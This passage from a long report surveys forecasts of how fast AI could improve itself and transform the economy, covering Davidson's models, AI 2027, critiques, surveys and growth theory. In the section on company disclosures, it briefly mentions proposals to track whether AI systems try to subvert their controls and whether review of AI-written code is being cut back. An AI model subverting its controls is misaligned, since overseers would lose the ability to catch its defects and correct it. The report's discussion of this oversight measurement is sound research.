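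### Faster algorithms without faster progress elsewhere

The calibration treats capability as a single quantity. But Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could advance faster than broad ones. In that case, algorithmic progress could accelerate without broad abilities improving any faster.

Broad abilities will accelerate too only if improvements in algorithms keep carrying over to them. If the feedback loops have a total strength of 1.2, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency. But if each 1% gain also makes further gains carry over to broad abilities 0.3% less, perhaps because those abilities depend on data that AI can't easily collect, then progress in broad abilities would slow down even while progress in algorithms sped up.

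The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up first in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the results. Evidence from inside AI companies is consistent with this, since Claude's largest gains are in making code run faster, while its judgement of research directions remains mixed. However, a narrow acceleration might broaden. An AI searching only for better benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning after release, which would be useful almost everywhere.

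### What companies could publish

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of this evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues have listed data that companies could feasibly share, and the table gives the main items.

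| Quantity | What outsiders know | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithms | Estimates that differ widely | Computing power used to train each model since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total headcount | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately |
| Chips for experiments | Rough shares of computing power at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
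| AI researchers | Almost nothing about their cost | Spending on running them, by research area and over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates for several companies, but not over time | Yearly totals, with an index of input prices |
| AI's contribution to research | Surveys and benchmarks | Results on real training problems, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |

The best evidence on how much more capable models speed up research would come from a randomised trial in which some researchers used a more capable model than others. A company could test how well labour can replace chips by giving its teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both together,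 a larger AI workforce would not achieve much without more chips.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, several of which would help show how far automation has gone. These include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They argue that no single measure is reliable by itself, but that one can offset the weaknesses of another. A company that considers some figures too sensitive to publish could report them confidentially to auditors or governments, which might then release totals for the industry.

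Their other measures concern oversight, because a productivity figure can hide a decline in it. A company where people can't review code as fast as AI writes it could speed up by reviewing less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want companies to record where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often defects get past review, and whether AI systems try to subvert their controls. They also want separate figures for safety research and for research that makes AI more capable, in case AI accelerates the second more than the first. Anthropic has begun to disclose something similar. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. The Business Times reports that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and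 capability equally.

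## How long do forecasters expect the take-off to last?

Published forecasts of the length of take-off range from a few months to several decades, but most measure different intervals. Some forecasters measure from the point when AI can do a fifth of all intellectual work, others from when it can replace the programmers at one company. Some assume that nobody deliberately slows down, or that the stock of chips stays fixed.

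### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's median estimate is that, if AGI arrives by 2100, it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The estimate is based on a model, outlined in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that treats AI progress as growth in the effective compute used for training.

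The model starts with a guess at how much effective compute AGI would need. Davidson's median is 10^36 calculations using 2020 algorithms. He guesses that AI that could do 20% of tasks would need a ten-thousandth as much, or 10^32. The length of the take-off is the time effective compute takes to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

The speed of the take-off depends on spending, hardware and algorithms. Spending rises as the economic value of AI becomes obvious, paying for larger training runs and more research on chips and software. Davidson uses equations like Jones's to calculate how much progress that research produces, with diminishing returns. AI also does a growing share of the research. When AI can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, Davidson expects it to have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make that research about 1.3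 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks. In his simulations, this feedback shortens the take-off by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson thinks effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the take-off, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and 2 years at hundredfold growth. A three-year take-off would require growth of about 22-fold a year.

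The size of the gap matters at least as much as the growth rate, but the evidence for its size is indirect. At 22-fold a year, a tenfold gap would close in nine months and a 100-million-fold gap in six years. Davidson sees the comparison with chimpanzees as a reason to expect a small gap. If a chimpanzee's brain couldn't do 20% of human tasks even after training for them, and a human brain is about three times as large, then making a model three times as large might be enough to close the gap. That would take roughly ten times the training compute. It is also hard to hand over a fifth of someone's job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can take over part of the work may be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

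On the other side, machines often have large advantages at some tasks and none at others. Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could similarly automate a fifth of today's tasks without coming close to automating the others. He finds this argument strongest if AGI turns out to be very hard to build.

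His probabilities reflect both possibilities, and they change a good deal with the starting assumptions.

| Length of take-off | Main forecast | Counting only tasks in AI research | If AGI needs only 10^31 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column shows a slower take-off because AI research is probably easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20% of all work, it can already do well over 20% of AI research, so a take-off measured from the 20% research mark starts earlier. Davidson called all these numbers non-robust, meaning that new arguments could easily change them. His guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence also assumes that people don't choose to go slower.

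### Which of its inputs are out of date?

Both computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group that Kokotajlo leads. In 2023, Davidson's model put AGI around 2040. Updated with newer data, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The change is largest for algorithms. Davidson cited estimates that algorithmic efficiency for image recognition doubled every 10 to 16 months, or grew 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year, though he suspected that language models were improving faster. Recent estimates for AI software range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If the gap is still 10,000-fold, faster growth means a shorter take-off.

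However, some of the acceleration that Davidson expected during the take-off may have come early. He pointed out that companies can raise the share of the world's chips used for AI only for so long, and the increases they have already made leave less room for growth later. The 10^36 requirement has also lost much of its credibility. Davidson took his approach from an earlier report that based the requirement on the human brain, while the AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends now give better evidence. Nobody has measured the gap, so the most important input to the three-year median is still a judgement.

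### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starts at a later point, when AI can do all the research on AI software, and has no fixed end point. They estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would then happen in a single year. They count a tenfold rise in effective compute as a year of progress, because that is the recent yearly rise from chips and software together. The forecast holds the stock of chips fixed, so the whole rise has to come from better software.

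The simulation draws three quantities at random and repeats the calculation many times. The first is the immediate speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research, which ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold with a middle value of 8. The second is r, the returns to research effort, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The third is how much software can still improve, which ranges from 6 to 16 years' worth of progress.

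Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

A rough calculation shows why the first figure is so much higher. Suppose software used to become three times as efficient every year, and automation makes progress eight times as fast. If r is exactly 1, the pace then stays constant and software improves about 6,600-fold in a year, which is 3.8 years of progress at the old combined rate. The initial speed-up is therefore enough without further acceleration. Ten years of progress would take 2.6 years at that pace, so fitting it into one year requires either a larger initial speed-up or a strong feedback loop, as well as enough room for improvement. At the low end of their range, software reaches its limits after six years' worth of progress, so ten years' worth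 in one year is impossible however strong the feedback is.

The limits are probably the least certain of the three inputs. They come from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, followed by reviews of those guesses. In a reply to a critic, the Forethought author accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20% may therefore be too low, even if the other two inputs are right.

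### The forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which one company's AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind that speed. They divide the take-off into three steps between four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer. It is also fast and cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing power runs 30 copies for every human researcher, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.
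- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the company's median researcher. The gap is twice as large.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

They first estimate how long the company's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more training compute. They then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research. The superhuman coder makes research only about 5 times as fast, even though it makes coding perhaps 100 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

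Their central estimates are enough to reproduce the method approximately. The last column of the table assumes that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each unit of work between two milestones.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up at the start and end | Approximate time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
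| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |
| Whole take-off | 118 years | | 10 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, gives a median take-off of about a year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. The scenario itself is faster, with superintelligence in December 2027. The simulation's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, which corresponds to a take-off of anywhere from three months to more than seventy years.

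The interval is so wide because most of the human work comes at the end, where there is the least evidence. For the last step, the 80% interval for humans working alone is 2.4 years to a million years. The forecast depends just as much on how far AI speeds up research. If AI never made research more than 25 times as fast, the last two steps would take about four and a half years (114 ÷ 25) instead of less than six months.

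Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first step to take 0.3 years, with a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. Four forecasters they consulted from the company FutureSearch expected it to take 0.55 years, with a 90th percentile of 2.1 years. This difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about the later steps.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team based the speed-ups on rough calculations and surveys, including questions about how much better a company's top researchers are than its typical ones. Some of the human-only times were Kokotajlo's ideas, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to the remaining milestones. He considers this the biggest weakness of the method, because it's hard to know how to ask anyone how many years a milestone would take without AI.

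### The later model and research taste

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a model that also accounts for growth in computing power. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which could replace all of a leading company's programmers. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder, which has to match a human workforce thirty times as large and thirty times as fast. Another milestone, *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, is close to strong AI and requires a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

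The model separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Even with unlimited coding labour, a shortage of computing power for experiments would soon limit research. Lifland recalled that, in the model, such labour makes research perhaps 15 times as fast at most. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so an AI with five times the taste gets five times the research value from the same chips. The group therefore expects a very fast take-off, if there is one, to come mainly from improvements in taste.

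Each tenfold rise in software efficiency requires 10^β times as much accumulated research and improves the AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M. Better taste alone can keep progress accelerating if M is greater than β. (This is the same condition as c × r > 1, with M as c and 1/β as r. This β is not the one in Jones's equation.) For example, if a tenfold rise in efficiency requires three times as much accumulated research, progress accelerates if the resulting improvement in taste makes research four times as productive, but not if it makes research only twice as productive.

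To estimate M, the group surveyed people about the gap in taste between the best and the median researcher at an AI company, then looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields. To estimate β, it ran the model from the 2010s onwards and chose a value that fitted the progress since then. The estimate of M assumes that taste will improve at about the same rate as skills AI has already mastered. This is a large assumption because a computer can score a game or a test far more easily than a choice of research direction.

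With Lifland's parameters, the feedback loop weakens in the median result. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took only about 70% as long. With a first doubling of four months, five doublings would take 30 months in the new model and 11 in the AI 2027 forecast. But the uncertainty is large. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027.

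Superintelligence could still arrive if the loop faded, since companies would still be adding chips. Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware, which would speed up the slower take-offs most. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power.

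He had adjusted the date of the automated coder in roughly the opposite direction, adding time for unknown mistakes in the model. He thought unknown mistakes were also a reason to expect a slower take-off, but found the reasons to expect a faster one stronger. The increase from 43% to 60% therefore comes from his judgement about processes the model omits, rather than from the model itself.

### What changed in 2026

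In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that he and Lifland had shortened their median forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder by about a year and a half, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. They shortened their medians for AI that matches top experts by about the same amount, so they expected the take-off to start sooner but its first part, between these two milestones, to last about as long as before.

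The next update, from AI Futures Project in August, directly changed how the model handles take-off. The model now simulates the training of the leading company's best system and so includes the delay from retraining, which made very short take-offs less likely. Early results from a test of research taste had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to expect faster improvement in that skill. The authors also clarified a point that had been ambiguous in earlier versions: their forecast assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A forecast of the real world would have to allow for such delays.

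Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with this update, adjusted the model's results. He capped the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts, to represent the automation of hardware research. He gave equal probability to caps of two, five and ten years and to no cap. In a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months, to account for bottlenecks that a simple model might miss. He thinks taking hardware properly into account would make take-offs of more than five years quite unlikely.

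Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder was mid-2028. *AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, describes how governments could delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted. These dates suggest a take-off of roughly one and a half to two and a half years, though the scenario's date may not be anyone's median.

### How well have these forecasts done?

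The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 by comparing real progress with the scenario's. In April the group thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it raised its estimate to 70–90%. It counted some predictions as misses. For example, China had not merged its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had shown no progress.

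The grades are weak evidence about the length of take-off, because the scenario's take-off begins only in March 2027. Stretching the 13-month forecast to match the slower progress so far would give 14 to 19 months, but there is no good reason to do so, because progress before automation depends mostly on chips and human researchers, while progress afterwards depends on feedback that hardly exists yet. The most relevant measure, AI's contribution to research, is further behind the scenario than the others. According to the grading, this is partly because the scenario overestimated that contribution at its starting point.

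The older work also contained errors. The model that predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, which did not account for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Correcting this and related problems made the forecast date about two years later. The take-off forecast was less vulnerable to this mistake because it compares AI with humans who start from the same level of technology and so face the same difficulty.

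titotal, the pseudonymous author of a long critique of the AI 2027 models, attacked another assumption about the arrival of the coder, that each doubling of AI's time horizon would be quicker than the last. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever horizon AI starts from. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland defended the general shape of the curve, on the grounds that AI which beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. But he said that the original figure of 90% was crude and had merely seemed reasonable. When the interviewer suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045 instead of 2027, Lifland called the dependence on intuition unavoidable for now. This criticism bears mainly on when the take-off starts. The human-only times are open to the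 same objection, and they determine how long it lasts.

Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the assumptions of take-off models and check their predictions against events, as rigorously as scientists test climate models. They add that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate such models against. This is especially true of take-off, which has never happened.

### What AI researchers expect

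Most of these forecasts come from a small circle of people who know one another's work. AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger groups of AI researchers. In its surveys, it measures take-off from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of the emergence of strong AI, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress worldwide in the same period. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of the emergence of strong AI, and an 80% chance that machine intelligence would by then have made global technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times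 as fast.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. As the survey described the argument, AI would do nearly all research and development, and technological progress would become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 29% of respondents said the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% said it was unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2022, the median answer was "about even chance".

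Those respondents expected a much slower take-off than Davidson or Lifland does, though many thought a fast one possible. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT, when AI did very little AI research, and most respondents had probably given the subject little thought. Small changes in wording also affect the answers greatly. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking when a milestone will arrive can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

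The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligence, with unusually low thresholds for both. An AI counts as a weak AGI if it passes a handful of specific tests, including a conversational one and a video game. It counts as superintelligent if it can match the best humans at every task people could do in 2021, or can design machines that can. This second threshold is closer to strong AI than to superintelligence in the usual sense, so the question mostly covers the approach to strong AI and leaves out most of what Bostrom or Chalmers meant by a take-off.

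### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

The table sets the main forecasts beside their start points, end points and conditions.

| Forecast | From | To | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | AGI by 2100 | Median 3 years; 25% under 1 year, 20% over 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of AI research | AI could do 100% | AGI by 2100 | 30% under 3 years, 70% under 10 |
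| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | No deliberate slowdown | Probably under 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI software research | No fixed end | No new chips | 60% for over 3 years of progress in one, 20% for over 10 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Coder in March 2027; no added training compute | Median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
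| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Computing power keeps growing | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | None | 10% within 2 years |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Same | Same | None | 60% within 30 years |

Much of the difference among the modellers' forecasts comes from how they define take-off. Davidson's first three rows all give his own beliefs at one time, yet they range from less than a year to a median somewhere between three and ten years. The gap between his main median of three years and the one-year median behind AI 2027 is well within that range, and the AI 2027 forecast starts when AI has already taken over much of the research. Lifland's forecast changed between April and December 2025 partly because he switched to a weaker first milestone. Even with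 the old milestone, though, his new model gives a 38% chance of a take-off no longer than the old median, down from 50%.

The difference between the modellers and the surveyed researchers is harder to explain. High-level machine intelligence is a more demanding starting point than Davidson's AGI, because the machines must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Starting from more capable machines should shorten the remaining time. Yet Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year, while the median researcher in 2016 gave a 10% chance to something similar within two years. The survey's end point may explain some of the gap, since machines vastly better than humans at all professions would need excellent robots, and the seven years between the forecasts may explain some more. Most of it looks like real disagreement about how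 strongly AI would speed up its own improvement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions in their forecasts of AGI generally.

Each modeller considers a range of durations plausible, and that range is wider than the gaps between the modellers' medians. Davidson gave a 10% chance to a take-off of less than three months and a 20% chance to one of more than ten years. Better evidence about the models' parameters would narrow these ranges only if forecasters also agreed on which model to use. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's December post that disputes about how to model take-off currently matter more than evidence about the parameters, and that he expected little such evidence within the following year.

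## Would the economy and the physical world change as fast as AI?

Most of those forecasts stop when AI reaches superintelligence and do not estimate how quickly factories, hospitals, power grids and incomes would change. World output could still be growing at 3% a year after a take-off in capabilities if nobody had yet built or approved anything the AI had designed. Output could also take off without superintelligence. If AI stayed at the level of human experts but became cheap, and equally skilled robots did the physical work, the economy could add AI and robot workers as fast as it could build them, and growth might rise to several times today's rate.

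### Three economies, each faster than the last

The oldest argument for rapid economic change comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that estimates of world output over two million years fit well with three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each of these *growth modes*, and grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before.

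| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Roughly 225,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250 times faster |
| Industry, at its recent pace | About 15 years | 60 times faster |
| Industry, at the pace Hanson expects it to reach | About 6 years | 150 times faster |

The last row comes from Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which argues that the change from farming to industry isn't over. He assumes that the next change will resemble the last two. If growth speeds up by another 150 to 300 times, a doubling time of six years becomes one or two weeks. He bases the date on how much the economy grows in each mode, which is a few hundredfold, or eight or nine doublings. The industrial economy has already had several of these. According to *Phase Shifts*, a blog essay about Hanson's argument, he expected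 the next change to begin in less than 70 years.

Two past changes are very few to extrapolate from, and the answer depends on which numbers one uses. For example, applying the 60-fold speed-up to the recent doubling time of 15 years gives a new doubling time of three months. The early data are also poor. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* had built a statistical model of the same history and still doubted that elaborate mathematics told us more than a verbal debate would. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. The pattern is a reason not to assume that 3% growth is permanent, but it can't show that AI would end it.

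### Machines that do all the work

Growth theory suggests how AI could speed up economic growth. Workers receive about 60% of income in the United States. In a standard model with that share, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Some of that output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output.

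Suppose an economy run entirely by machines invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Its growth rate then depends on how much a machine produces in a year compared with what it costs to build.

| Yearly output per $1 of machines | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 1.7% | 42 years |
| $0.67 | 8.3% | 8.7 years |
| $1.33 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| $2.67 | 48% | 1.8 years |

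Full automation alone wouldn't cause explosive growth, since the economy in the first row grows more slowly than today's. But under full automation, each improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out two versions of this result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If machines make all the goods while technology improves at a steady rate, growth keeps speeding up but output remains finite at every date. If machines also produce new ideas, output can become infinite in finite time.

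Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They considered *increasing returns to scale* the strongest argument for it. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much using the same ideas, because any number of factories can share one design. If they also have better ideas, they produce more than twice as much. Extra output no longer leads to a larger population, but it could pay for more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that growth ten times faster than today's was plausible once AI could replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They also reported Davidson's 2021 estimate of a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

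Strong AI covers only intellectual work, so for output to grow this way, people or machines must also do physical work such as laying cables and pouring concrete. AI could begin by guiding people through physical jobs they had never trained for. Later, robots could build more robots. If a group of robots, together with the mines, power stations and factories that supply it, could build a copy of the whole system in a year, the total would double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten. A shortage of a single part that only people could make would slow the whole expansion, so it would probably start well below its eventual speed.

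### Automating a small share of tasks

Explosive growth might not require anything close to full automation. The study of feedback loops by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek covers the whole economy as well as AI research, and it found that bottlenecks needn't prevent explosive growth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four, explains the argument without the mathematics. AI that can do some tasks raises output directly. It also helps researchers improve software, chips and everything else, and the extra output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings in more than a dollar of output.

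If each extra dollar leads, through reinvestment, to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25, and so on, the total comes to $2. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10. There is a sharp threshold when each dollar leads to another full dollar, because the total then has no limit.

Three facts determine whether the economy in their model is past this point: labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each part of the economy. With estimates from past research, Davidson and colleagues find that:

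- automating 8% of the tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate;
- automating 13% would make growth explosive;
- automating a task in research on computer hardware contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished unusually slowly.

In another simulation, AI does all research on software and only 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Output then becomes infinite within six years.

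These thresholds are so low largely because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which lets plentiful work by AI make up for scarce work by people. The four economists say they think bottlenecks are important and that this version of the model leaves them out. History supports their view. If Davidson is right that people have automated more than 80% of the intellectual tasks of 1700, the model's assumption implies that workers' share of income should have collapsed, unless new tasks for people replaced the old ones, but workers still receive most income. Even just above the threshold, growth might take many decades to become dramatic.

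### Weak links

Charles Jones, who wrote the equation behind most models of AI research, also makes the best-developed case for slow growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. He calls such tasks *weak links*, because output depends most on whichever necessary task is scarcest. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, engines and computers.

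A product might need 90 weeks of design, planning and paperwork, followby 10 weeks of physical testing that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the product takes 19 weeks instead of 100. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the product takes just under 11. Even if the first part took no time, the testing would still take 10 weeks, so the product can be finished at most ten times as fast.

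The same logic applies to a national economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested the idea on American data since 1950. Machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, which compounds to more than a fourfold difference over 50 years. Automating a task brings almost no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as productivity at the task grows at the machine's faster rate. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth in the private business sector would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had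 kept improving at the same rate.

Jones and Tonetti then project this process forwards. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. In both cases, the last weak links slow the acceleration. One input is shaky because the two economists used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

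Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth, but dispute the dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that the faster projection has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers. The objection has force because the projections extend the pace at which specialised machines took over tasks one at a time, while strong AI would by definition be able to do all intellectual tasks at once. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines have taken over every task.

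The limit on output can also be high enough to allow a boom. Suppose physical tasks make up 40% of the economy, only people can do them, and AI supplies unlimited intellectual work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, output can rise to 2.5 times its old level, or to 6.25 times if all the displaced office workers become equally good at physical work. Reaching those levels would mean annual growth of about 10% or 20% over ten years, but only about 2% or 5% over forty. Physical tasks therefore limit how much output can grow before robots can do them, but the speed of that growth depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

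### Trials, building sites and old habits

Some of the slowest steps involve waiting for the physical world. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved at most two days out of eleven months. The rest of the time went into making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. New power stations and chip factories also take years, and landowners and neighbours can delay both.

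But the vaccine also shows that governments can choose to shorten some delays. Earlier vaccines usually took many years. Governments sped this one up by paying for factories before they knew whether it worked and by letting stages of testing overlap. They might do the same for other inventions if the benefits were large enough. Better simulations might also reduce the number of experiments needed. Still, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) expect physical tasks to hold research back for now. In their model, the extra ideas that AI helps to discover raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even if AI advances extremely fast. They call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

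Organisations also take time to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that turning advances in AI methods into useful products, and getting those products adopted, will take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, as with self-driving cars, which companies have had to introduce city by city while they collected evidence of safety.

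One answer is that strong AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan the factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. A firm might take it on much as it would a new remote employee, without rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI would have to learn it on the job, and that someone must still be responsible for its mistakes.

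Competition between countries is probably the stronger answer. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 2% and 20% a year, the second would be about five times as large as the first after a decade. A government that banned the technology would face heavy pressure to lift the ban, and a single large country that allowed it could change the world's output. But many countries might adopt similar restrictions, as they have for nuclear power and human cloning. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that firms might keep employing people to do research that AI could do at the same cost, because adoption is slow or the law requires it.

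Adoption will probably also be uneven. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms that automate a task collect data that help them automate similar ones. A few sectors can become fully automated while the rest of the economy lags, because data from one kind of work are little help in automating another. This feedback between automation and data still leads to explosive long-run growth if the economy keeps reinvesting.

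### What the economic data show

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in economic growth. He reasoned that if computers were starting to replace other inputs, there should already be signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Five of his seven tests came out negative. In the other two, the trends would lead to a singularity in about a century or more if they continued.

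His data ended before today's AI, and tests of this kind can miss a change that has barely begun. More recent figures show large investment and small effects. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that American investment in software and information-processing equipment was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and that growth would have been markedly weaker without AI. But building a data centre adds to output even if its AI doesn't prove useful, so productivity is a better test. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American labour productivity grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its pre-pandemic trend. Not all of that increase can be attributed to AI, since the period also includes the recovery from the pandemic.

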